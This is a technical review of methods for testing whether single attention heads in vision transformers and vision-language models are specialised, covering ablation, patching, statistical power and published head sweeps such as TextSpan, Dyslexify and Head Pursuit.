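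A single quality can't produce this pattern. Colour accuracy is lower without A than without B, so the quality would have to be lower without A, but shape accuracy is lower without B, which would require the opposite. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general proof, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora. The proof assumes only that neither measure ever falls when the underlying process improves. Neither deficit has to be pure, so removing A could also lower shape accuracy by a few points, as long as the two results cross.

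The proof rules out a single shared cause, but it doesn't show that colour has its own module. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which distributed networks produced double dissociations without having separable parts. For heads, the safe reading is that the model depends on A more for colour and on B more for shape. Other components may carry out much of the processing for both.

The absence of a double dissociation is also hard to interpret. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on several simple cognitive tasks, then tried to disrupt one task at a time. In one type of network, removing groups of individual units gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Removing directions that cut across many units raised the index to between 0.37 and 0.47, so the tasks were separable, but not unit by unit. For vision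 models, Saha and colleagues measured which images lay close together in the content and style parts of the representation. As a next step, they propose a behavioural test that removes the content part and compares object recognition with texture judgements.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Ablation tests whether the model needs the head. Patching tests whether the head's output is enough to change the answer. The experimenter runs the model on the red car, stores the output of head 5, then runs the model on the blue car with the stored output in place of the head's own. Let $m$ be the score for "a red car" minus the score for "a blue car". The share of the difference that the patch carries across is

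$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{blue}}}{m_{\text{red}} - m_{\text{blue}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 on the red car, −4 on the blue car and 1 after patching, then $R = 5/8$, and the model now classifies the blue car as red. The model's answer about shape should stay the same, and patching a sibling's output should move $m$ much less.

A head can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose heads A and B both detect red, and a later layer needs a signal from only one of them for the model to answer "red". Removing A from the red-car run doesn't change the answer, but patching A's output from that run into the blue-car run changes the answer to red, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Now suppose the later layer needs both signals. Removing A spoils the answer on the red car, but patching A alone into the blue-car run has no effect because B's signal is still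 missing, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

Patching can reveal a redundant head whose ablation has little effect, but it doesn't always. If later layers add up the signals from several colour heads, the patched head's signal is combined with those of the others, which still carry blue, so $R$ may be small. A head that is "sufficient" by this test is sufficient only when the rest of the model is working normally.

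### Accuracy, margin or divergence?

The choice of measure can change which head looks important. In this invented example, a model shown a red car divides its probability among four colours. The logit margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of red's probability to that of the most likely other colour. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k / q_k)$, where $p$ is the intact distribution and $q$ is the one after ablation. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

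| Head removed | Red | Orange | Blue | Green | Correct? | Margin | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | Yes | 1.10 | 0 |
| Head P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | Yes | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Head Q | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Head R | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.01 | No | −0.05 | 0.11 |

Accuracy falls only when head R is removed, although removing Q does almost the same damage. The margin falls by about the same amount for Q and R but doesn't detect the removal of P. The divergence is by far the largest for P, whose removal only swaps two wrong answers. It detects any change well, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse, or at what. For a claim about colour, the margin on colour pairs is usually the most informative measure, with accuracy reported alongside it to show whether the loss has practical consequences. However, an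 ablation that halves all the logits also halves the margin without changing any answer.

For encoders such as DINOv2, which need a trained classifier (a probe), it also matters whether the probe is retrained after ablation. Suppose a colour probe trained on the intact features scores 90 percent, and the same probe scores 78 percent once the head is removed. A new probe trained on the ablated model's features scores 89 percent. The 12-point drop shows that the head supplied colour in the form the original probe relied on, while the new probe's score shows that nearly all the colour information remains somewhere in the features. A retrained probe measures only what remains, and it can use traces of colour that the original probe didn't, so its score should never be the only evidence that a head doesn't matter.

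Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, report a milder case of the same effect. They compared a standard DINOv2 model with one they had trained differently, using each model's features to classify ImageNet photographs. Their model was 1.4 points worse with a nearest-neighbour method, which has no weights to train, and 0.8 points worse with a trained linear classifier.

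### How many heads, and how many images?

When there is no effect, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive one time in twenty. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of a ViT-Base and none of them has any effect, about 7 will still appear to. Testing five features on each head raises the expected number to 36. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.035 percent for 144 tests. The protocol's first step avoids this stricter threshold, because the researcher picks one candidate on one set of images and then runs only one test, on another set.

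The number of images sets the smallest effect a test can detect. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, and 2.8 points for 200 images. A one-point drop on 200 images is therefore not enough on its own to show that ablating the head reduces accuracy.

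These figures are too pessimistic for ablation, however, because the intact and ablated models see the same images. Suppose that, on 50,000 images, ablation turns 300 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right. The net loss is 100 answers, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If the two models had seen different images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25 points, and the loss would be too small to detect. With the same images, those that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Only the 500 changed answers count, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{500}/50{,}000$, or 0.045 points, and the loss is more than four standard errors from zero.

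Pairing helps less with small samples. On 200 images, an ablation that corrects no wrong answers must make at least 6 correct answers wrong to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, a drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy. Correcting for 144 heads raises the minimum to 13 answers, or 6.5 points. A search of every head on a few hundred images will therefore find only very strongly specialised heads.

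The calculation should treat the red and blue versions of one car as a single unit, because they are not independent images. The test for selectivity has to be on the difference between the loss for colour and the loss for shape, because one loss can be significant and the other non-significant even when the two hardly differ.

### Two claims from 2026 that await this test

He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* that the heads of an image encoder divide into object specialists and background specialists. Their evidence comes mainly from attention maps. For each head, they calculated how often a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch, and scored the head from 0.5 (no preference) to 1 (a perfect preference in either direction). The average score was 0.606 in an encoder whose tokens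 can attend to the whole image, and 0.577 in one whose layers mostly confine attention to small windows.

Both averages are closer to no preference than to a perfect preference. The score also uses whichever direction is stronger in each image, which pushes it above 0.5 even for a head whose preference flips at random. However, the paper reports that heads keep the same preference from image to image. Across 16 publicly available models, the scores for the two kinds of encoder did not overlap, so the score seems to capture something about the attention design.

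He and colleagues removed heads in groups. When they replaced the outputs of the eight heads that lean most strongly towards objects with their means, the average score over 23 tasks fell by 1.25 points. It fell by 1.07 points when they did the same to the eight heads that lean least towards objects. They conclude that individual heads are interchangeable, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The two averages could be similar even if each group mattered for different tasks, and none of the reported scores separates information about objects from information about backgrounds. Removing all 16 heads lowered scores by 13 to 17 points on three tasks that depend on fine visual detail or printed text. It didn't lower the score on a reasoning benchmark, but the intact model scored only 29 percent there, so the score had little room to fall.

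A direct test would be to paste the same objects onto different backgrounds and measure how well the model names the object and the scene. Removing one object head should then make the model worse at naming the object, and removing one background head should make it worse at naming the scene.

Nozawa and colleagues added two terms to DINOv2's training that tie a head's attention to particular regions of the image. In the standard model, the average attention maps of the heads in the last layer mostly concentrate around the centre. In theirs, different heads concentrate on different places. The entropy of a typical head's attention, which is 1 when attention is perfectly even, fell from 0.88 to 0.75, meaning that its attention became narrower. The heads together still covered the image, since the entropy of their averaged attention barely changed.

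The closest they come to a causal test is a search for images that contain a chosen object. They kept only the two heads, out of 16 in the last layer, that attended most to the object's region, multiplied their outputs by eight, and set the rest to zero. On a standard set of everyday photographs, this raised the precision of the search from 52.7 to 55.9 percent in their model, and from 54.2 to 55.2 percent in the standard one. This is some evidence that a pair of heads can be sufficient for the task. But they compared the pair with the full set of heads, not with two heads picked at random, so part of the gain could come from the selection procedure itself. They mention switching off individual heads as a possible use of the model but don't test it. To test the claim about position, one could place the same object in each part of the image in turn and check whether removing a head that favours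 the top left harms recognition only there.

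## Which heads in vision models have passed such a test?

No single head in an image encoder seems to have passed the full test yet. The test requires removing one head, comparing it with its siblings and showing that a second feature survives. Some groups of heads have come close, and so has one head in a model that generates images. The claim that individual heads in a vision model specialise comes mainly from the 2023 CLIP study by Gandelsman and colleagues, who gave the model's late heads text labels and then tested the location labels by removing several heads at once. Most later studies have also removed groups of heads.

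### How TextSpan labels a head

Gandelsman and colleagues first looked for the layers that contribute most directly to CLIP's image vector. They replaced the direct contributions of the attention layers with their means, starting from the first layer, and accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four. In ViT-L, the encoder they labelled, these layers have 64 heads in total.

Their labelling method, TextSpan, uses the space that CLIP's images and sentences share. For one head, the experimenters record its direct contribution $c_k$ to each image $k$. They also need a pool of candidate sentences, and they had ChatGPT write 3,498 of them. TextSpan then repeats three steps:

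1. Take the dot product of every sentence vector with every $c_k$, and find the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
2. Add this sentence, $t^*$, to the head's list.
3. Subtract the direction of $t^*$ from every $c_k$ and from every sentence vector, so that the next sentence has to account for different variation.

For the head's contributions, the subtraction is

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, t^* \rangle}{\lVert t^* \rVert^2} \, t^*$$

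TextSpan uses only the variation in a head's output, so the constant part of the output doesn't affect the head's list. The list describes the variation, which is the part that mean ablation removes.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that 60 sentences per head capture most of the information needed for classification. They kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along the directions of its 60 sentences, and replaced everything else in the final sum with means. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25 percent to 72.77 percent. Accuracy was lower still when they used common English words or random directions instead of the sentences.

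The experimenters then read the lists and named a theme where they saw one:

| Head in ViT-L | Theme | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
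| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

Many heads have no clear theme. The top five descriptions for one head in layer 20 mention wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may not correspond to any coherent property, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that some heads make sense only in combination with others. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a score for how well a head's descriptions fit a single concept, so the judgement depends less on the reader.

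A head with a clear theme is still only a candidate specialist. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for similar images using one head's output at a time, and showed that the information is present in that output. Searches with a colour head returned images with matching colours, and searches with a counting head returned images with the same number of objects. But this doesn't show that CLIP depends on either head. In layers 21 and 22 alone, four heads have lists made up mostly of colours, so removing one of them might have little effect even if all four labels are right.

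### Heads that carry the background

The Waterbirds dataset offers a test of the location labels. Its makers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify a bird when the background doesn't match. If some heads carry information about the background, removing them should improve accuracy on the mismatched images.

Gandelsman and colleagues picked out all the heads they had labelled as carrying geographical location or the location in the image, and replaced their direct contributions with means. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The figures are percentages:

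| CLIP encoder | Intact | Best of five random draws | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The ViT-L result is impressive because removing the location heads gave a gain 15 points larger than the best of five random draws of heads. The evidence from ViT-B is weaker, since removing random heads gave more than half of the improvement there. In ViT-H, removing random heads didn't help at all, but removing the location heads gained only 6.1 points.

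The experimenters removed the location heads together, so this was not a single-head test, and any one of the heads might have made little difference alone. They also measured only direct effects. Waterbirds measures only how well the model sorts birds, not whether the edited model still counts objects or recognises colours as well as before.

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, choose background heads by removing them one at a time instead of reading descriptions. For each correctly classified image, they search for a compact region that is enough to preserve the model's prediction, and treat this region as the object. They then paint over the rest of the image with its average colour and measure how much the prediction changes, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. A head's score is the average fall in this background influence when they set the head to zero:

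$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(B_i - B_i^{(-h)}\right)$$

Here $B_i$ is the influence of the background on image $i$ in the intact model, and $B_i^{(-h)}$ is its influence without head $h$.

The score has two weaknesses as a test of specialisation. If a model recognises a duck by the water around it, the region that preserves its prediction may contain water, so the method can count background as part of the object. A head can also score highly without being specific to backgrounds. If removing it makes every prediction less sensitive to the image, the influence of both background and object falls, but the score measures only the change for the background. Subtracting the change in the object's influence would correct for this.

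Maliha and Hougen then remove the 16 highest-scoring heads together, so their accuracy results apply to the group rather than to any one head. In InternVL2-26B, a vision-language model, removing them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.9 to 86.2 percent and overall accuracy from 87.4 to 91.8 percent. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4 to 84.7 percent. After the removal, predictions still depended on the object, and far more than on the background.

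The comparison on these two datasets was with another pruning method, MDP, which reached 71.1 and 64.6 percent. This doesn't show what removing 16 random heads would do, and the random draws in ViT-L are a reason to test that. Removing a head can also help for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* reports that removing one harmful head from CLIP raised its average recall in image–text search by up to 1.2 percent.

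*CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 points on three standard sets of labelled images. Yet when Maliha and Hougen removed only the early, middle or late members of the 16 heads, accuracy fell by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. Both results could be true if the heads are harmful only in combination, but that would need a direct test.

### Heads that read printed text

CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a pizza if someone has written "pizza" across it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for such errors. They provide the most complete evidence so far of a specialised group of heads in an image encoder.

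They first trained a linear classifier on the class token at each layer to identify the added word. Accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the model, to more than 99 percent at the end. To find the heads that bring in this information, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. They scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to those two rows. In ViT-B, a few heads stood out, all in the second half of the model.

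A high score shows only where a head attends, so Hufe and colleagues then tried removing heads. They went down the list, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero, and kept the head in the removal set only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final set had 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B, and between 24 and 29 heads in four larger models.

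Removing the eight heads from ViT-B gave these results, in percent:

| Task | Intact | Eight heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Classify ordinary photographs (ImageNet-100) | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Classify the same photographs with misleading words added | 46.9 | 66.8 |
| Classify photographs of food (Food-101) | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick the word shown in an image from a short list | 55.5 | 25.0 |

The model lost more than half of its ability to read and still recognised objects almost as well as before. The ImageNet-100 result is partly a product of the method, which stops before ordinary accuracy falls too far. Food-101 is a better check because it played no part in choosing the heads. The effect also appeared when the words were handwritten on notes attached to real objects instead of added digitally. Accuracy on those photographs rose by 9 to 31 points across the five models. In a CLIP model for diagnosing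 skin lesions, the same procedure raised accuracy on one set of images with misleading labels from 62.1 to 81.4 percent, and accuracy on the unlabelled images stayed at about 84 percent.

Comparing head removal with blurring shows roughly how much of the text's influence passes through these heads. When Hufe and colleagues detected the misleading words and blurred them in the image, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 46.9 to 68.5 percent. Removing eight heads achieved about 92 percent of that improvement. In ViT-G, a much larger model, removing heads achieved only 67 percent of the improvement from blurring, so more of the text's influence seems to pass through other parts of that model.

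Hufe and colleagues also gradually varied the share of the class token's attention that stayed on itself in each selected head, rescaling its attention to the patches to make up the rest. As this share rose, the misleading words had less effect. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on replacing a head's output with zeros.

The study's main missing control is a comparison with random sets of heads of the same size. It also has no double dissociation, so reading could simply be more fragile than object recognition. That explanation is not very convincing, since general damage would be unlikely to make the model better at recognising objects with words on them.

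One member of the group, head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, is a strong candidate specialist in its own right. It has the highest attention score, and its class token attends more to the patches when an image contains text. The amount of attention distinguished images with added words from the originals with an area under the curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the apparent mistakes were ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright notices, so the head was responding to real text. The search for heads to remove starts with this one, but the accuracy tables give results only for removing the complete sets, not for removing this head alone.

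Other methods also point to heads in late layers that read text. TextSpan found one in ViT-L. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that the *ResiDual* study, which examined the geometry of head outputs, found letter-reading heads in these layers.

### Heads in the language model

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, adapted TextSpan's approach to the language-model heads of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model. They replaced TextSpan's pool of sentences with the model's output vocabulary, in which each word or part of a word has its own direction. To find colour heads, they kept only the colour words and ranked the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output these words could explain.

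They then reversed the sign of the selected heads' outputs and had the model write captions for everyday photographs. Reversing 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words. For example, a caption about a small dachshund in a pink sweater no longer mentioned pink. Reversing 16 heads selected for emotions or for quantities removed most of the corresponding words. Caption quality, measured by a standard score that compares the captions with human ones, stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five increased the target words by more than 60 percent.

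Basile and colleagues used the best random controls among these studies. They drew ten random sets from the unselected heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set. The results therefore can't be due simply to which layers the heads were in or how many there were.

However, reversing a head's output is a stronger intervention than zeroing it, because it moves the output twice as far and gives later layers the opposite of the usual signal. If a head normally promotes the word "pink", the reversed head suppresses it. The experiment shows that these heads can control colour words, but not that the model needs them to produce those words. It also doesn't show that the model can no longer detect colour, since a good caption can leave colour out. Asking the model what colour the sweater is would help to settle whether it still can.

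Basile and colleagues also reversed heads while the model classified digits, traffic signs, satellite images and textures. Reversing 32 selected heads sharply reduced accuracy on all six datasets, while reversing random heads did much less damage. Reversing heads chosen for one set of digits also reduced accuracy on another set of digits and on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. In general, reversing heads did more damage on datasets similar to the one used to choose them. General damage to the model would probably not depend on the content of the images in this way.

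In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) tested individual heads by patching rather than ablation, in two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5. They paired each of 50 images with a copy that had one object digitally removed, then patched one head's output at a time from the run on the original image into the run on the edited copy. They scored each head with the same kind of ratio as $R$ in the red-and-blue-car example, but based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

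Only a few heads had large scores, either for deciding whether the object was present or for giving the coordinates of a box around it. Most were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the heads for the two tasks as largely distinct. Two heads were in the top ten for both tasks in LLaVA, and one was in InternVL.

The longer lists suggest that the two tasks share more heads than this description implies. In LLaVA-7B, 20 of the top 50 heads were the same for both tasks. Its language model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share only two or three.

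To test whether the model needs these heads, Schaumlöffel and colleagues set increasingly large groups of them to zero. Removing the heads with the highest localisation scores reduced localisation accuracy much more than removing the same number of heads with scores near zero. But removing the heads that mattered most for recognising the object also caused a large drop in localisation accuracy. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then locates it.

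This ablation measured only localisation, so it doesn't show that removing the localisation heads leaves recognition intact. The comparison heads also probably came mostly from different layers, because nearly all the heads outside the critical layers had scores near zero. Random heads from the same layers, as in *Head Pursuit*, would be a fairer control.

### When experimenters remove just one head

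*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) describes a head that looked highly specialised but mattered little alone in MinerU2.5, a vision-language model that transcribes documents. When the model wrote the word "Forbidden", this head, in layer 16, placed 50.1 percent of its attention to the image on the patches that contained the word. For the Greek letter α in a formula, the share was 75.6 percent. Removing the head changed only spacing or notation in the examples, and in a table it changed nothing. When the experimenters removed the 20 highest-ranked heads together, errors appeared in the content, but the experimenters note that those errors can't be attributed to this head alone.

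The closest a single head has come to passing such a test is in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies a model that turns random noise into an image over many steps. In this model, cross-attention heads carry information to the image tokens from the words of the prompt, which specify some shapes and their arrangement.

The experimenters cut the connection between one head at a time and the words for the objects. For head 3 in layer 4, this reduced the share of correct shapes from 90 to 76 percent, while other heads had minimal effects. When they instead cut the connection to the words for the spatial relation, only head 8 in layer 2 mattered, and its effect was larger. These results are strong evidence that the two heads are specialised, because the experimenters also tested the other heads in the model.

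This is close to a double dissociation, but each ablation removed only one kind of word from the head's input. Inserting the relation head's output at chosen positions in the image made the object head attend from those positions to the word "square", which is some evidence of sufficiency. The relation head seems to mark where a shape should go, and the object head seems to use that mark. Both heads depend on text instructions, however, so the result doesn't show that a single head can recognise a shape in a photograph.

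### What the positive cases have in common

All of these models learned from images paired with text. This section includes no comparable positive case from a supervised classifier such as the original ViT, or from a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2. The available methods may be part of the reason, since TextSpan and *Head Pursuit* both need a way to compare a head's output with words.

The specialised heads found in image encoders tend to be in the second half of the model. TextSpan's design leads to this result, because it examines only direct contributions, which come mostly from the last layers. The typographic heads are better evidence for the pattern, since Hufe and colleagues scored every layer. In language models, the important heads can be nearer the middle.

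Apart from the image generator, the clearest effects come from removing or reversing between 8 and 32 heads at once. These are usually a small share of the model's heads, from 1.6 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 10.1 percent in the ViT-L version of CLIP that Hufe and colleagues tested.

The features are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the task. Backgrounds and printed words can mislead the model, so removing the heads that detect them makes it more accurate, which random damage is less likely to do. A caption can lose its colour words and still describe the photograph correctly. Shape and texture would be harder to isolate in an image classifier because they help identify the object, so losing either could look like a general decline in accuracy.

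## What do sweeps over every head find?

Researchers picked out the specialised heads described so far because of something in their attention or output. A single-head sweep instead removes every head in turn and records each effect, so it shows how often a single head matters. In most published sweeps, the majority of removals hardly change the score, a few clearly harm the model, and some improve it.

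### The first sweeps, in language models

Michel and colleagues ran an early sweep on a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 6 layers of 16 heads. They set each of these 96 heads to zero, one at a time, and scored the translations in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly at the 1 percent level, and 4 of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests, so most of the eight effects are probably real.

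Michel and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. BERT's accuracy did not fall significantly for any layer. The translation model also did about as well for most layers, but it lost 13.56 BLEU when they reduced the last layer in which the decoder attends to the encoder's output. They call a head redundant if the model does about as well without it. Their definition is broader than the one used here because it includes idle heads.

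In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested how few heads a translation model needs. They attached an adjustable gate to each of 48 encoder heads and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. With 38 gates closed, the model scored only 0.15 BLEU lower. The heads whose gates stayed open longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object.

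This experiment differs from a sweep because the encoder kept training while its heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over some of the work. It shows how many heads the task requires after retraining, which may be far fewer than the original model uses. The same applies to the vision study *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which reports that retrained ViT-Base and ViT-Small models exceed 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet with slightly more than 16 heads.

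### Two first-layer heads in a ViT

In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed each head in turn from a supervised ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, the 10 that the model predicted best and the 10 it predicted worst. To remove a head, they set its attention weights to zero, which makes its output zero. They compared the model's final probabilities before and after each removal, and used cosine distance to compare the output of the head's own attention layer before and after.

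On average, heads 4 and 9 in the first layer had by far the largest effects on the final probabilities. (Head numbers in this section start at 0.) In head 4, each patch attends almost entirely to itself. Without this head, "macaw" dropped out of the model's top five predictions for a photograph of a macaw. Li and colleagues then zeroed only parts of the attention matrix for that photograph and found that the damage came entirely from removing attention between patches.

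Head 9 is a more doubtful case. Its importance for the macaw came from the class token attending to itself. But the class token enters the first layer with the same contents for every image, so a head that mostly copies it back to itself adds nearly the same vector every time. Zeroing the head removes that vector, as in the cat-and-dog example. Replacing the head's output with its mean would keep the vector, so head 9 would probably look much less important.

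The two kinds of measurement can disagree, as they did for head 4 in the second layer, which makes each patch attend to the patch above. Removing this head changed its own layer's output considerably and consistently across images, but barely changed the final prediction. Li and colleagues attribute the small effect on the prediction to a head in the third layer with a similar attention pattern. They didn't remove the two heads together, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

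An average over 1,000 images can also hide a head that matters a great deal for some of them. For example, in a photograph of an overskirt, the class token in head 9 of the last layer attended to a fence in the background, and removing the head raised the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of sunglasses, the head attended to the face, and removing it lowered that probability. These two effects would partly cancel in an average.

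### How redundancy varies with depth in DeiT

Yun and Ro swept both the standard DeiT-Tiny, with three heads per layer, and their six-head version. They zeroed heads within one layer at a time and left the other layers intact. The intact versions scored 72.14 and 72.95 percent on ImageNet. For each layer, Yun and Ro reported the best score they could get after removing one head, and the best score after removing all heads but one. These are some of the resulting losses, in percentage points:

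| Layer | Remove one of 3 | Remove one of 6 | Keep one of 3 | Keep one of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 2.13 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The first two columns of losses show only a weak trend with depth. The smallest loss in the three-head version is in layer 6, and the largest in the six-head version is in layer 7, at 0.37 points. The trend is clearer when only one head is kept. In the six-head version, the average loss is then 2.8 points in the first six layers and 1.4 points in the last six. Later layers therefore seem to have more redundant heads.

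The heads' attention maps also become more alike in deeper layers. In the three-head version, their average cosine similarity is 18 percent in layer 3 and 92 percent in layer 11. This is consistent with the ablation results, although similar maps don't prove that the heads carry the same information.

Yun and Ro report the best score for each layer, so their figures describe only the head whose removal does the least harm in that layer. Removing one head could lower the score by 0.04 points and removing another in the same layer could lower it by 10, and the table would list 0.04. The results show that nearly every layer has at least one head that can be removed with little loss, but they can't show whether removing any other head would cause a large one.

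The effect of removing a head also depends on how many heads the layer has. Removing one head of three takes out a third of the layer's attention output, and in all but one layer even the least harmful of these removals lowered accuracy more than removing one head of six. Yun and Ro also tested a narrower version of Swin-T, a vision transformer with up to 24 heads in a layer. Some removals slightly improved its accuracy, and keeping just one head of 12 or 24 lowered accuracy by only 0.95 points on average.

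### All 144 heads of a CLIP-type model

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* has the most complete published results for an image encoder. Its appendix lists the score after removing each head individually. The model is the ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on Chinese captions. The task is to find the right photograph for each caption in a validation set of 1,000 image–caption pairs. The score, mean recall, averages how often the right photograph ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten.

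To ablate a head, the experimenters multiplied the attention that every token pays to the patches by 0.1, then rescaled each token's weights so that they again sum to 1. If $\alpha_{i0}$ is the weight token $i$ gives to the class token, its new weight for patch $j$ is

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{0.1\,\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{i0} + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{i0})}$$

If a token gives 20 percent of its attention to the class token and 80 percent to the patches, the edit changes the split to 71 and 29 percent. This is only a partial ablation, because the head still produces an output, now made mostly from the class token, which beyond the first layer can contain information about the image. The edit also does almost nothing to a head that already attends mainly to the class token. A head like number 9 in the first layer of Li and colleagues' ViT would look vital under zeroing but irrelevant under this edit.

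The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9. The table groups the 144 results by how far they moved from that figure:

| Change in mean recall | All heads | Heads in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1.0 to 3.7 points | 11 | 7 |
| Loss of 0.4 to 0.9 points | 7 | 0 |
| Change of 0.3 points or less | 112 | 2 |
| Gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points | 13 | 2 |
| Gain of 1.2 points | 1 | 1 |

More than three-quarters of the removals changed the score by at most 0.3 points, including all 24 in the first two layers. Removing head 1 in the last layer did the most harm, lowering mean recall to 76.2. The next most harmful removals were head 2 in the ninth layer, which lowered it to 76.6, and head 11 in the fourth, which lowered it to 77.2. Removing head 6 in the last layer helped the most, raising mean recall to 81.1.

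The concentration in the last layer fits the model's design, since heads there write directly to the class token just before the model uses it to produce its output. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found their two prominent heads in the first layer. The two sweeps used different models, tasks and ways of removing a head, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

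Sweeps of larger systems are harder to compare, but one gave a similar result. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed heads one at a time from models that answer questions about images, and found that the effect was spread over many heads. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) removed random sets of heads together from their video models, which have 384 heads each, instead of sweeping every head. They argue that single removals have small effects that are sensitive to variation in the evaluation.

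### Why the best of 144 results is too good

The gain from removing head 6 is the largest of 144 gains, all measured on the same 1,000 pairs. Each measured gain combines the true effect of removing the head with chance error from the choice of images. Picking the largest gain favours heads for which that error was positive, so the largest measured gain tends to be bigger than the true one.

Suppose no head had any true effect and chance alone gave each measured change a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The largest of 144 independent changes would then be about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, a gain of about 0.8 points. The expected gain from ablating that same head on new images would be zero.

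The improvement from removing head 6 may be due to chance. Without it, the right photograph came first for 61.5 percent of captions instead of 60.4 percent, a net gain of 11 captions. As calculated earlier, a result corrected for 144 heads needs at least 13 changed answers, all in the same direction, to be significant. The gain in the top ten was 14 captions, which would be significant only if no caption got worse. The evidence that removing head 1 does harm is much stronger. The right photograph came first for a net 57 fewer captions, which would be significant unless more than about 250 of the 1,000 captions changed between right and wrong.

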